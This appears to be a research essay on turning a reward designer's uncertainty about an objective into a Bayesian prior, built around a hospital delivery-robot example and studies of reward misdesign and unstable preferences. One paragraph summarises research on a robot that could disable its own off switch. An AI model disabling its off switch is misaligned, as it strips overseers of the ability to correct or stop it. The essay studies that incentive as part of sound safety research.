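# Eliciting a designer's uncertainty about an objective as a prior for reward learning

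## Why a written objective is better treated as a guess

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what an AI system does or brings about. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system learns by trial and error to collect the highest total it can. The designer, who decides what to reward, steers the system through this rule, so errors in the rule lead to errors in behaviour. Reward learning methods infer what the designer really wants from evidence she provides, such as demonstrations of a task or choices between two ways of doing it. Elicitation is an older practice from statistics in which an interviewer questions a knowledgeable person and expresses what that person knows as a probability distribution. An interviewer can use it to question a designer about an objective she has not fully worked out, and a learning system can then take the resulting distribution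 as its starting point.

### Features, weights and a delivery robot

Researchers mostly write rewards as weighted sums. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, has the usual set-up. A feature is something measurable about a situation, such as elapsed time. Features add up over a whole run of behaviour, or trajectory, and the total reward is

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

where ξ is the trajectory, φ₁(ξ) to φₖ(ξ) are its feature totals, and the weights w₁ to wₖ fix how much each feature counts for or against. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend this linear form because it keeps the computation manageable and leaves weights that a person can read. Anything more complicated can go into the features.

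Suppose a robot that carries medicines between hospital wards loses 1 point for every minute a delivery takes and x points for every close pass, say within half a metre of a person. The designer writes x = 5. Shi and Knox note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so the designer has only one number to choose. With a minute fixed at 1 point, x is a trade-off ratio, the number of minutes of delay the designer would accept to avoid one close pass.

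The close pass is already a stand-in, because the hospital wants the robot not to frighten or hit anyone, and half a metre is a distance a sensor can measure. The right x depends on the distance chosen. If the designer had drawn the line at twenty centimetres, each close pass would be more alarming and she would presumably want a larger penalty. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, contrast the weight of a star, which has meaning outside any statistical model of it, with parameters that have meaning only inside their model. The penalty x is the second kind, so it is harder to ask about.

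The true objective is the reward function that would express what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one she writes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward function as a random variable because the agent does not know it. The agent optimises a proxy because the true function is too complex to codify exactly. Shi and Knox report that even expert practitioners commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error, and still end up with redundant terms and with rewards that rank behaviour differently from how people do. For example, a designer who tried 3, then 8, and stopped at 5 because the robot looked sensible has found a number that worked in the corridors where she tried it.

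*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a system should treat a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

### What the number 5 leaves out

Two designers can hand over the same file, with x = 5, and differ greatly in how sure they are of that value. One has run delivery robots in several hospitals and is very sure of 5. The other picked 5 because it looked reasonable and, on reflection, would accept anything from 1 to 40.

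A robot that takes the file literally still makes an assumption about how sure the designer was. It acts as though she had assigned probability 1 to the value 5 and 0 to every other value, which is more confidence than even the confident designer has.

Some invented figures show the effect of this. Suppose x, the penalty for a close pass, can be only 1, 5, 15 or 40 points. The confident designer puts 96% probability on 5. The unsure designer puts 40% on 5 and spreads the rest over the other values. The robot can take a busy corridor, with one close pass, or an empty route that adds 8 minutes, for a penalty of 8 points. A robot that takes x = 5 literally chooses the corridor. Averaged over the confident designer's beliefs, the corridor's penalty is 5.2 points, so it is still the better route. Averaged over the unsure designer's beliefs, the penalty is 10.7 points because the high values raise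 the average so much, even though she thinks each is less likely than 5. The detour is then the better route.

The difference grows once the robot starts to learn. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, is

P(w | e) = P(e | w) × P(w) / P(e)

Here w is a candidate for the true objective (in the example, a value of x) and e is a piece of evidence. The prior, P(w), is the candidate's probability before the evidence. The observation model, P(e | w), is the assumed probability that the designer would produce this evidence if w were what she wanted. P(e) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The posterior, P(w | e), is the candidate's probability after the learner accounts for the evidence.

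Suppose an engineer shows the designer recordings of both routes and she prefers the slower one. Assume she picks the recording with the higher true reward 90% of the time, whatever the true x. Her choice then has probability 0.9 if x is 15 or 40, and 0.1 if x is 1 or 5. Multiplying the prior probability of each x by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the following.

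| Value of x | Confident designer, prior | Confident designer, posterior | Unsure designer, prior | Unsure designer, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.7% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 96% | 82.8% | 40% | 9.5% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 11.6% | 30% | 64.3% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10% | 21.4% |
| Average x | 5.2 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 18.7 |

If the designer is confident, the odd choice is better explained by a slip than by 5 being wrong, and the robot should keep using the corridor for now. If the designer is unsure, a single choice is enough to make 15 the leading candidate. A second, independent choice of the same kind would lower the probability of 5 to 37% even for the confident designer. The literal robot would still give 5 a probability of 100% after a thousand such choices, because it gave every other value a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

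Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system which only maximises expected reward acts exactly as if the average weights were the true ones, however wide the spread around them. Had both designers' beliefs averaged 5, the robot would have driven the same routes for both until some evidence arrived. The spread matters when the system learns, can ask questions, or plans cautiously.

### Where learning systems get their priors now

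Bayesian methods for reward learning need a prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume one and concentrate on the observation model, but they concede that their method cannot perform well unless the prior puts weight on a reasonable approximation to the true reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* addresses the problem that human teaching often leaves some features underspecified. It proposes detecting those features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, then using that information to build an informed prior and to direct the person's attention in later questions.

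Shi and Knox don't use probabilities. Their procedure keeps a region of weights that agree with everything the designer has said so far. It then asks her to compare two invented trajectories, chosen so that either answer cuts the region roughly in half, and repeats until the region is as small as she likes. They consider the definite set of weights it outputs an advantage. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But each answer discards part of the region for good, so if the designer makes one mistake or hasn't made up her mind, the procedure can rule out the true weights. No one could tell from the final weights whether she had been certain throughout.

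None of these methods builds its prior from the designer's own account of how sure she is, though that account may well be useful. The unsure designer in the example knew that her 5 was uncertain, but the file had no place to record that.

### Structured expert judgement

Risk analysts and statisticians have long elicited such distributions from people. In structured expert judgement, or expert elicitation, an interviewer follows a fixed protocol to question one or more experts about an uncertain quantity, then fits a probability distribution to their answers. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) explains that a protocol can reduce the systematic errors people make when questioned casually. His main example is a one-day workshop in July 2014, commissioned for the UK Department of Health, at which five health specialists judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged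 85 and over would change by 2035. They produced a skewed curve with a long tail towards large increases, whereas a casual inquiry might have produced a single percentage.

The idea that a probability can measure one person's degree of belief goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed it. According to O'Hagan, people began to take it seriously as a tool for decisions in the 1960s and 1970s, around the time the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were showing how unreliable quick judgements of quantity can be. Mikkola and colleagues trace the elicitation of priors for statistical models to work by Winkler in 1967. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper on environmental health, describes the Delphi method as one of the first formal procedures. Experts using this method answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers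 between rounds.

Several fields now use elicitation regularly. The drug company GSK routinely elicits priors from experts and uses them to calculate a planned trial's chance of success, according to *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*. The US drug regulator's non-binding draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), accepts that formal elicitation may help "in some cases" to settle how far a trial should lean on outside data. The European Food Safety Authority published *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), and *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) reports twelve courses that taught the methods to the authority's staff and experts. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness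 estimates*, ecologists asked specialists how intact African animal and plant populations remain under nine kinds of land use. Elicitation was also a key aid to decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during the long volcanic eruption that began in 1995, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019).

Eliciting a prior from experts is most attractive when data are scarce. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a rare childhood disease of the blood vessels. A conventional design would have needed 513 patients, but the investigators expected to recruit 40, so they elicited a prior from specialists and updated it with the trial data.

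But wide use is weak evidence that the distributions are good. Jiang and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of elicited beliefs, and four of the five rare-disease trials they list used no established framework. In natural resource management, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, complain that expert judgement often comes from informal and largely untested procedures. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review that also ran its own experiments, found that the recommendations for almost every choice of method lacked empirical evidence. Part of the problem is that the true values of the quantities experts estimate seldom become known. Mikkola and colleagues add that most people who build Bayesian models still do not use formal elicitation, partly because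 they lack convenient tools and convincing success stories.

### The question for reward learning

It is unclear whether methods of this kind can turn a designer's tentative objective into a distribution whose stated confidence is justified. A specialist in vascular disease has experience treating patients, and a trial will eventually test her estimate, whereas the hospital designer would be estimating something about her own wishes. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics that some people know enough about to make informed predictions from topics that nobody does, and it is not obvious which group a half-formed preference belongs to. Before anyone can score such a distribution, someone has to define what would make it wrong.

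Eliciting a distribution might not be worthwhile even if the result is trustworthy. It takes busy people's time, and O'Hagan advises that when later data will be plentiful, formal elicitation may be needed for only a few quantities or for none. A robot that could collect thousands of comparisons from its designer would probably end up near the right x from almost any prior that did not rule that value out. An interview is more useful where such evidence is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, as it is for close passes to patients.

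An elicited prior must also be compared with two alternatives that take little effort: the literal 5 and a deliberately vague prior. The FDA warns that when data carry little information about a parameter, a vague prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely and shift the estimates considerably. A flat prior on x from 0 to 100 has an average of 50, so a robot planning on that average would take a 49-minute detour to avoid passing one person, which neither designer would want. Eliciting a prior is worth the effort if a robot that starts from it serves the designer better than one that starts from either alternative.

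## What would make a distribution over an objective right or wrong

If a glaciologist gives a range for how much an ice sheet will shrink by 2050, later measurements can show that the range was wrong. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if the things to which she gives 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. It is much less clear what could prove the unsure hospital designer wrong if she says she is 80% sure that x, the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to avoid one close pass, is between 2 and 20.

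*Regulation under Uncertainty*, a talk on expert judgement (Morgan, 2006), describes the clairvoyant test, under which a probability distribution over a quantity means something only if a person who could see everything would know which value to look up. "The retail price of gasoline in 2008" fails, since the clairvoyant would have to ask where, at what time of year and for what octane. "The right penalty for a close pass" fails more badly, since she would have to ask who decides what is right, and after how much thought. She might look up the value the designer would settle on given unlimited time, the designer's verdicts on particular journeys, or the verdicts of the people the robot passes.

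### The value she would reach with enough time

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that a person could write down her preferences exactly, given enough time. Until she has done so, she is unsure which reward function would express them. The paper calls this specification uncertainty and contrasts it with empirical uncertainty, which is ignorance of facts. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply but has not yet multiplied 17 by 243 needs no new information to find the product, but she can still guess it wrong.

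A designer can have both kinds of uncertainty about the environment. She may not know how the hospital lifts work, and even if she did, she would not know in advance which code would simulate them correctly. Marklund and colleagues hold that uncertainty about the reward, however, is only specification uncertainty.

In the delivery robot example, the designer's x depends partly on how often a robot passing within half a metre makes a patient stumble, which is a fact about patients, and partly on how much she thinks harm to a patient matters. She could separate the two by rewarding the robot for avoiding falls and using its model of the hospital to predict how often they happen. As long as the feature is a stand-in like "close pass", her range for x reflects uncertainty about both. It helps to know which is larger, because an incident log can reduce her uncertainty about stumbles, but she can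 only work out how much a frightened patient matters by thinking further.

This standard can't be checked directly, because nobody ever sees the finished specification. An interviewer could approximate it by noting the designer's range, giving her two weeks with recordings and incident reports, and checking whether the value she then writes falls inside the range. But two weeks is not "sufficient time", and she might have reached a different value if she had reviewed different material. Marklund and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that deliberation has a single end point.

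### The designer's belief and the prior in the robot

In their paper, they also consider whose uncertainty a prior expresses. Researchers commonly treat it as the agent's, as the same three authors did in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). In the later paper they prefer to treat it as the designer's, and they explain why in an appendix. The designer chooses the prior she installs in an agent, much as she chooses the learning algorithm, so the prior is part of what is being evaluated and cannot also be the standard for evaluating it.

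The unsure designer's belief about x averaged 10.7. Suppose an engineer ignores it and installs a prior with 25% on each of her four candidate values (1, 5, 15 and 40), which averages 15.25. The robot can avoid one close pass by taking a 12-minute detour. It takes the detour, which gains 3.25 points in expectation under its own prior but loses 1.3 under the designer's belief. A robot that maximises expected reward will always appear to have chosen the best route when judged by its own prior, however bad that prior is, so finding a mistake requires a belief held outside the robot.

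Designers sometimes have reason to program a robot with a different level of uncertainty from their own. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that could disable its own off switch, and finds that the more uncertain it is about what the human wants, the stronger its incentive to leave the switch working. A designer who knows the spread of customers' preferences from market research could strengthen that incentive by making the robot more uncertain than she is. But the paper advises designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose well among its options.

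So an installed prior can be useful or harmful, but calibration is a property of the designer's belief, and an interviewer can hope to assess it there. Evaluating the robot against that belief does not make the belief any better. If the designer is badly overconfident, a robot can score well under her belief and still frighten patients. Marklund and colleagues allow the robot to be evaluated against a third party's beliefs instead, but somebody would have to check those too.

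### Verdicts on journeys she has not seen

The designer's verdicts have the advantage of being observable events. Suppose the interviewer describes two journeys, one with a close pass and one with an 8-minute detour, and asks the designer how likely she is to prefer the detour after watching recordings of both. She says 40%. She then watches the nurse step aside during the close pass and the patient wait for his painkillers during the detour, and gives her verdict. If the interviewer has fixed the recordings, the wording and the date, the question is specific enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking for clarification.

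Watching the consequences matters because she may never have pictured them when she wrote x = 5. But luck can then affect her judgment. She will probably judge a close pass that happens to end in a fall more harshly than an identical pass that ends without incident, so she should see a fair sample of what follows close passes, including the many uneventful outcomes.

If the designer has a single stable x, she will judge every 8-minute detour the same way, so fifty verdicts test her belief about x barely more than one does. One outcome cannot show that 40% was the wrong probability. To test stated probabilities against outcomes, an interviewer needs many different trade-offs or many designers. Scoring rules and seed questions (questions whose answers the interviewer knows or will learn) are designed for this kind of test.

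People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots. In one, they found 683 pairs of closely matching exchanges where the same person had rated both, and in about 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. For pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

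A designer judging her own hospital has more reason to care than someone rating a greeting, so she may well be more consistent. But any inconsistency limits how confident a forecast of her verdicts should be. Suppose she gives her usual answer with the same probability each time and contradicts herself on a fifth of repeated pairs. Then she gives her usual answer only about 89% of the time, and nobody, including the designer, can be calibrated in claiming 95% confidence about her next verdict.

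### The people the robot passes

A designer may want something different from the people a system affects. French, Haywood and colleagues (2020), in *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management*, describe a nuclear accident in which the authorities want above all to keep radiation doses below a threshold, while the local population cares at least as much about reviving the area's economy. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) acknowledges that the relation between designers' and users' objectives is unclear. Letting a system adapt to its users takes control away from designers, who in safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars may need to impose limits in advance.

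If the right x is whatever patients and nurses would endorse, the designer's distribution is a forecast of what they would say in a survey. That makes it much easier to check, because her uncertainty is now about facts. But predicting what people would endorse is different from deciding what x should be. The designer could know every patient's opinion and still have to decide how much weight to give it, and patients could still disagree with each other even if nobody was uncertain about what each of them thought.

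Some of them may also refuse to name a number. The psychologists Baron and Leshner point out that if a few people in a survey claim that a forest has infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. The same problem arises when averaging over one person's uncertainty. If the designer gives even 1% probability to the view that no delay could justify a close pass, her average x is infinite and the robot will accept any delay to avoid a close pass. Presumably she would reject that policy, which suggests that she did not mean the 1% literally.

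### Preferences that the question creates

All these standards assume there is something in the designer's head for the interview to find. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff doubted this in the title of a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?" He, Slovic and Lichtenstein had already raised the problem in 1980 in *Knowing What You Want*, which said researchers took it as an article of faith that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions that careful questioning can bring out.

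Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the experiments that undermined this faith. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets. The safer bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and otherwise lost 5. The gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with experiments that addressed thirteen possible flaws, but the preference reversals persisted.

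In a later experiment, closer to the robot's situation, participants considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Of those asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The experimenters inferred from each answer which programme the person should choose, and only 4% of these inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. According to the explanation Slovic reports, people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose, because it supplies a good reason for the choice, and less when they match quantities.

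A trade-off ratio is a matching answer. If the effect carries over to hospital robots, a designer who states how many minutes a close pass is worth will give a lower x than she would by choosing between recordings. In the earlier example, the designer wrote 5 and then preferred an 8-minute detour, and the learner treated her choice as evidence that x was higher than she had written. That may be correct, but the two methods may also give different answers when she hasn't changed her mind, and then it is hard to say which x her 80% range described.

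Asking a designer what she wants can also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Questions are therefore most likely to change the preferences of an unsure designer, who is also the designer an interviewer has most to gain from questioning.

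### Predicting an answer that does not exist yet

The objection shows that an interviewer isn't reading off a number stored in the designer's head, but probabilities can still describe what she will choose. Even if she has no view about a particular pair of recordings until she sees them, she will either pick the detour or not, so a forecast made beforehand can be good or bad. The reversal experiments are evidence for this. Before running them, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic correctly predicted that people would choose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

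Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a developer can measure and may defend training on. They would not extend this to answers with no preference behind them, or to answers that depend on the wording or order of the options. This distinction is right, because a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about which recording the designer picks when the detour comes first, but if the order determines her choice, the forecast contains nothing that a robot should act on.

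So we need some reason to trust the procedure itself. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, compares the proper task of a survey designer to that of an architect building a defensible statement of value, rather than the archaeologist others had imagined uncovering one. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) holds that people construct specific preferences from more basic values, and the designer surely knows that she wants medicines to arrive on time and patients not to be afraid. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on trade-offs produced more stable statements of preference. Slovic also notes two market experiments that finally eliminated the reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

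These results favour verdicts people give after repeatedly experiencing the consequences over numbers they give without that experience. They do not show whether the repetition helped people discover what they wanted or only made their answers more consistent. Any test of calibration has the same problem, since a designer who has said "between 2 and 20" in an interview may stick to that range in her later verdicts, making her forecast look more accurate than it was. A cautious interviewer would wait some weeks before collecting the verdicts and use a different format from the one used for the forecasts.

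French and colleagues object at an earlier point, because they consider it unhelpful to model uncertainty about values. One of their examples is how much extra cost to accept for a reduction in radiation exposure, which is a trade-off ratio just like x. They want people to resolve such uncertainty by deliberation, with a sensitivity analysis to show whether the exact number affects the decision. They have a strong case when there is time to deliberate. But a robot that starts work next month will start before the hospital has finished deliberating. Somebody has to choose how the robot treats the values still under discussion, and a distribution can describe how far the deliberation has got.

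### When she has no ranking at all

Some doubts may remain however long a person deliberates. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person comparing any two options prefers one or is indifferent. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suspects that people's orderings may be only partial because they pursue many goals that have no common measure. In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) define ethical uncertainty as being unable to assign precise utilities to consequences, and treat it as different in kind from uncertainty about the state of the world.

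A small change to the options can help distinguish indifference from a missing preference. Say the designer cannot choose between the corridor and an 8-minute detour. If she found them exactly equal, cutting the detour to 7 minutes would make her choose the detour. If she still cannot choose at 7 or even 6 minutes, she may have no preference between them.

A single distribution misrepresents her because it has to give a definite probability that the detour is better, whereas a set of distributions can leave the question open. Suppose the set contains every distribution over x that she finds acceptable, and their averages run from 6 to 13. Under all of them, a 3-minute detour is better than a close pass and a 20-minute detour is worse. The result for an 8-minute detour depends on the distribution, so in that case the robot should ask her or follow a default rule she has approved. However,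 a wide enough set is compatible with any verdict she could give, so a fair test would have to penalise width as well as error.

### Differences that behaviour cannot reveal

Whichever standard an interviewer adopts, the evidence is what people do or prefer, and many different reward functions fit the same preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines when a reward expresses a designer's preferences. Let V(π) be the expected total of the rewards r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ that the robot collects under a policy π, a rule for how to act. The reward expresses the designer's preferences if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when its V is higher for every sufficiently large n. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies V(π) by c for every policy, so the preferences stay the same. This is the harmless rescaling that Shi and Knox noted. No such evidence could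 therefore show that a designer who deducts 1 point per minute and 5 per close pass is right and one who deducts 2 and 10 is wrong.

Shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to guide a learner, can be equally invisible. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and loses 1 for every metre it moves away. If it starts 60 metres from the ward, every completed delivery earns exactly 60 extra points, however much the robot wanders, because the gains and losses along the way cancel. The ranking of completed routes stays as it was. In general, the bonus for a step from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score attached to places, and its sum over a journey depends only on where the journey starts and ends. (If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the bonus becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).)

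Other differences between objectives affect the robot's behaviour in some places but not in others. In a hospital where every detour takes 8 minutes, a robot with x = 1 behaves just like one with x = 5, and a robot with x = 15 behaves just like one with x = 40. Verdicts there can test only the designer's probability that x exceeds 8. Adding detours of 3 and 25 minutes would separate all four values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, whose robot is to fetch a pot of gold along dirt paths. She never considers lava, so her reward omits it. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free settings she had in mind, so the omission matters only when the robot meets lava. A distribution that looks well calibrated on one ward may therefore be badly wrong on another.

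When the designer is uncertain about the objective, the choice of scale can change what the robot does. So far a minute has always cost 1 point, and the robot took the 8-minute detour because a close pass cost 10.7 points on average under her beliefs. If the close pass is instead fixed at 1 point, a minute costs 1/x. Her probabilities stay the same, and each candidate still ranks every route as before. But a minute now costs about 0.30 points on average, so the detour costs 2.4 points against 1 for the close pass, and the robot takes the corridor.

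The reversal happens because the second version shrinks the stakes when x is high. To choose between the versions, the designer has to say what she is unsure about, because both give the same verdict whenever x is known. If she knows how bad a late delivery is but not how bad a close pass is, the weight on a minute of delay should stay fixed. If she is confident about close passes but unsure how much delay matters, the weight on a close pass should stay fixed. The interviewer can also ask which route she would want the robot to take while she is still unsure of x.

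## How reward designers err and how sure they are of themselves

The hospital designer has usually written down a number before an interviewer meets her. Only a few small studies have looked at how people arrive at such numbers. Shi and Knox wrote in August 2026 that even experts design rewards by trial and error, and they cited two studies: a review of published rewards for self-driving cars, and an experiment in which thirty people trained an agent on a small grid. Psychologists have studied confidence far more thoroughly, but in people answering other kinds of questions.

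### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly through correspondence with their authors. The eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had all written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the result, and changed the weights or features until the car drove acceptably. This kind of trial and error is common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used it for their most recent reward.

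Knox and colleagues also worked out what the finished driving rewards implied. They imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. To see how much risk each reward tolerated, they looked for the crash rate at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

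G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 50, and parking earns nothing. Driving and parking then have equal expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 5/6. A car maximising this reward will therefore set off even with a one in seven chance of crashing, although the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for success. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest of them, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would still score higher by driving than by parking.

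These researchers presumably did not want such cars, and one of the papers was about a racing game. Knox and colleagues point out that under a heavy crash penalty, a car still in training may correctly learn not to move at all, and then it stops gathering experience. The designer therefore also has a practical reason to lower the penalty, and she may never raise it again.

The same thing could have happened in the hospital. Perhaps the designer tried x = 20, found that the half-trained robot would not leave the pharmacy, and went down to 5. In that case she chose 5 to make training work, and 5 is probably lower than the number of minutes she would give up to avoid a close pass. An interviewer should ask how she got to 5 before treating it as evidence of what she wants.

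### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues ran the most detailed study of reward designers at work. They recruited 30 people from four US universities who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

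The food and water could be in adjacent or opposite corners, and a valid reward had to work in every layout. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led an ideal learner to the intended behaviour when the corners were adjacent, but only 14 did when they were opposite. So 16 of the 30 experts had written a reward that failed to express the task, although the experimenters had told them exactly what it was.

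One participant's rewards show how this happens. The participant gave −0.05 points for each step spent hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for hungry only, 0.5 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither, a ranking that looks sensible. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects a little under 0.5 points a step. By a rough calculation, if the food is three steps away, going there and eating until thirst returns earns about 0.67 a step, so the agent goes. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back, which lowers the average to about 0.41. The agent then does better to stay by the water, hungry, for the whole episode.

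Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and the transcripts suggest that they erred because they judged how good each state was by itself. Most (83%) said something like the best state should get 1, the worst should get −1, and the rest should fall in between. A learning agent adds up rewards over time, but only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this.

The hospital designer could make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks that keeping away from people is good and adds 2 points for every minute the robot spends more than five metres from anyone. The robot still loses 1 point for every minute of delay, so it gains a net point for every minute it waits in an empty stairwell. If an interviewer asked her only how good or bad each kind of moment is, she might answer sincerely and still end up rewarding behaviour she would hate.

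The experiment also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it works worse with others. Booth and colleagues compared each participant's discarded rewards with the submitted one under three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that beat their final choice. One of them discarded a reward that produced 138,092 well-fed steps during training under one algorithm, and submitted one that produced 1,031 under the same algorithm.

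The 68% figure probably overstates how many participants showed bad judgement. Participants counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat the one they kept under any of the three algorithms, by a margin that works out to only four steps per episode in which the agent was not hungry. The experimenters had also promised a bonus for the best agents trained with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so participants had good reason to tune their rewards for that combination.

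Overfitting itself is easier to demonstrate with a computer experiment. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then lowered the algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 per step, so that later rewards counted for less, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

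The delivery robot's penalty of 5 is therefore specific to a particular set-up. If the navigation software already makes the robot slow down and steer wide near people, a small penalty will look sufficient, and the designer may become very sure of it. After a software update, the same penalty might produce a robot that brushes past patients. She could be justified in her confidence that 5 worked and still be much too sure of how many minutes a close pass is worth.

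### Judging a reward by reading it

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested whether practitioners can at least recognise a good reward. Their 11 participants had all done reinforcement learning research. They chose between pairs of finished rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, and could consult 12 recordings of the agent ranked from best to worst. They understood the ranking to be a task expert's. With only the rewards and the recordings, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.

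In other rounds the participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. If the two agree on P pairs of recordings and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

so agreement on five pairs out of six gives 0.67. With the score, the success rate rose to 93%, and with an additional chart of the disagreements it reached 95%.

But the score nearly gave away the answer, because the experimenters had generated the "expert" ranking from the same measure of success they used to judge the agents. The 65% is more interesting, because many of these people could not tell which of two sets of four numbers would work, even though they knew the goal, had ranked examples in front of them, and spent 11 minutes on average, twice as long as with the score.

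In a follow-up closer to real design work, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights for a simulated Moon landing. The participants watched 15 pairs of recordings in which an expert had marked the better landing, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. All could see the total reward their current weights gave each recording, and six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

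The groups are tiny, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Five success rates with a mean of 20% can have a standard error of 20 points only if one is close to 100% and the other four are close to zero. So four of the five people in that group, which averaged about 50 adjustments per person, stopped with weights that almost never landed the craft on the pad. They may have been tired rather than sure. They also had no chance to watch a trained agent before they submitted, which most designers would insist on.

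The hospital designer has only one number to set and can picture what it means, but she may never have worked out that with x = 5 the robot will make 11 close passes to save an hour. If an interviewer tells her this, she may well give a different x.

### Novices and language models

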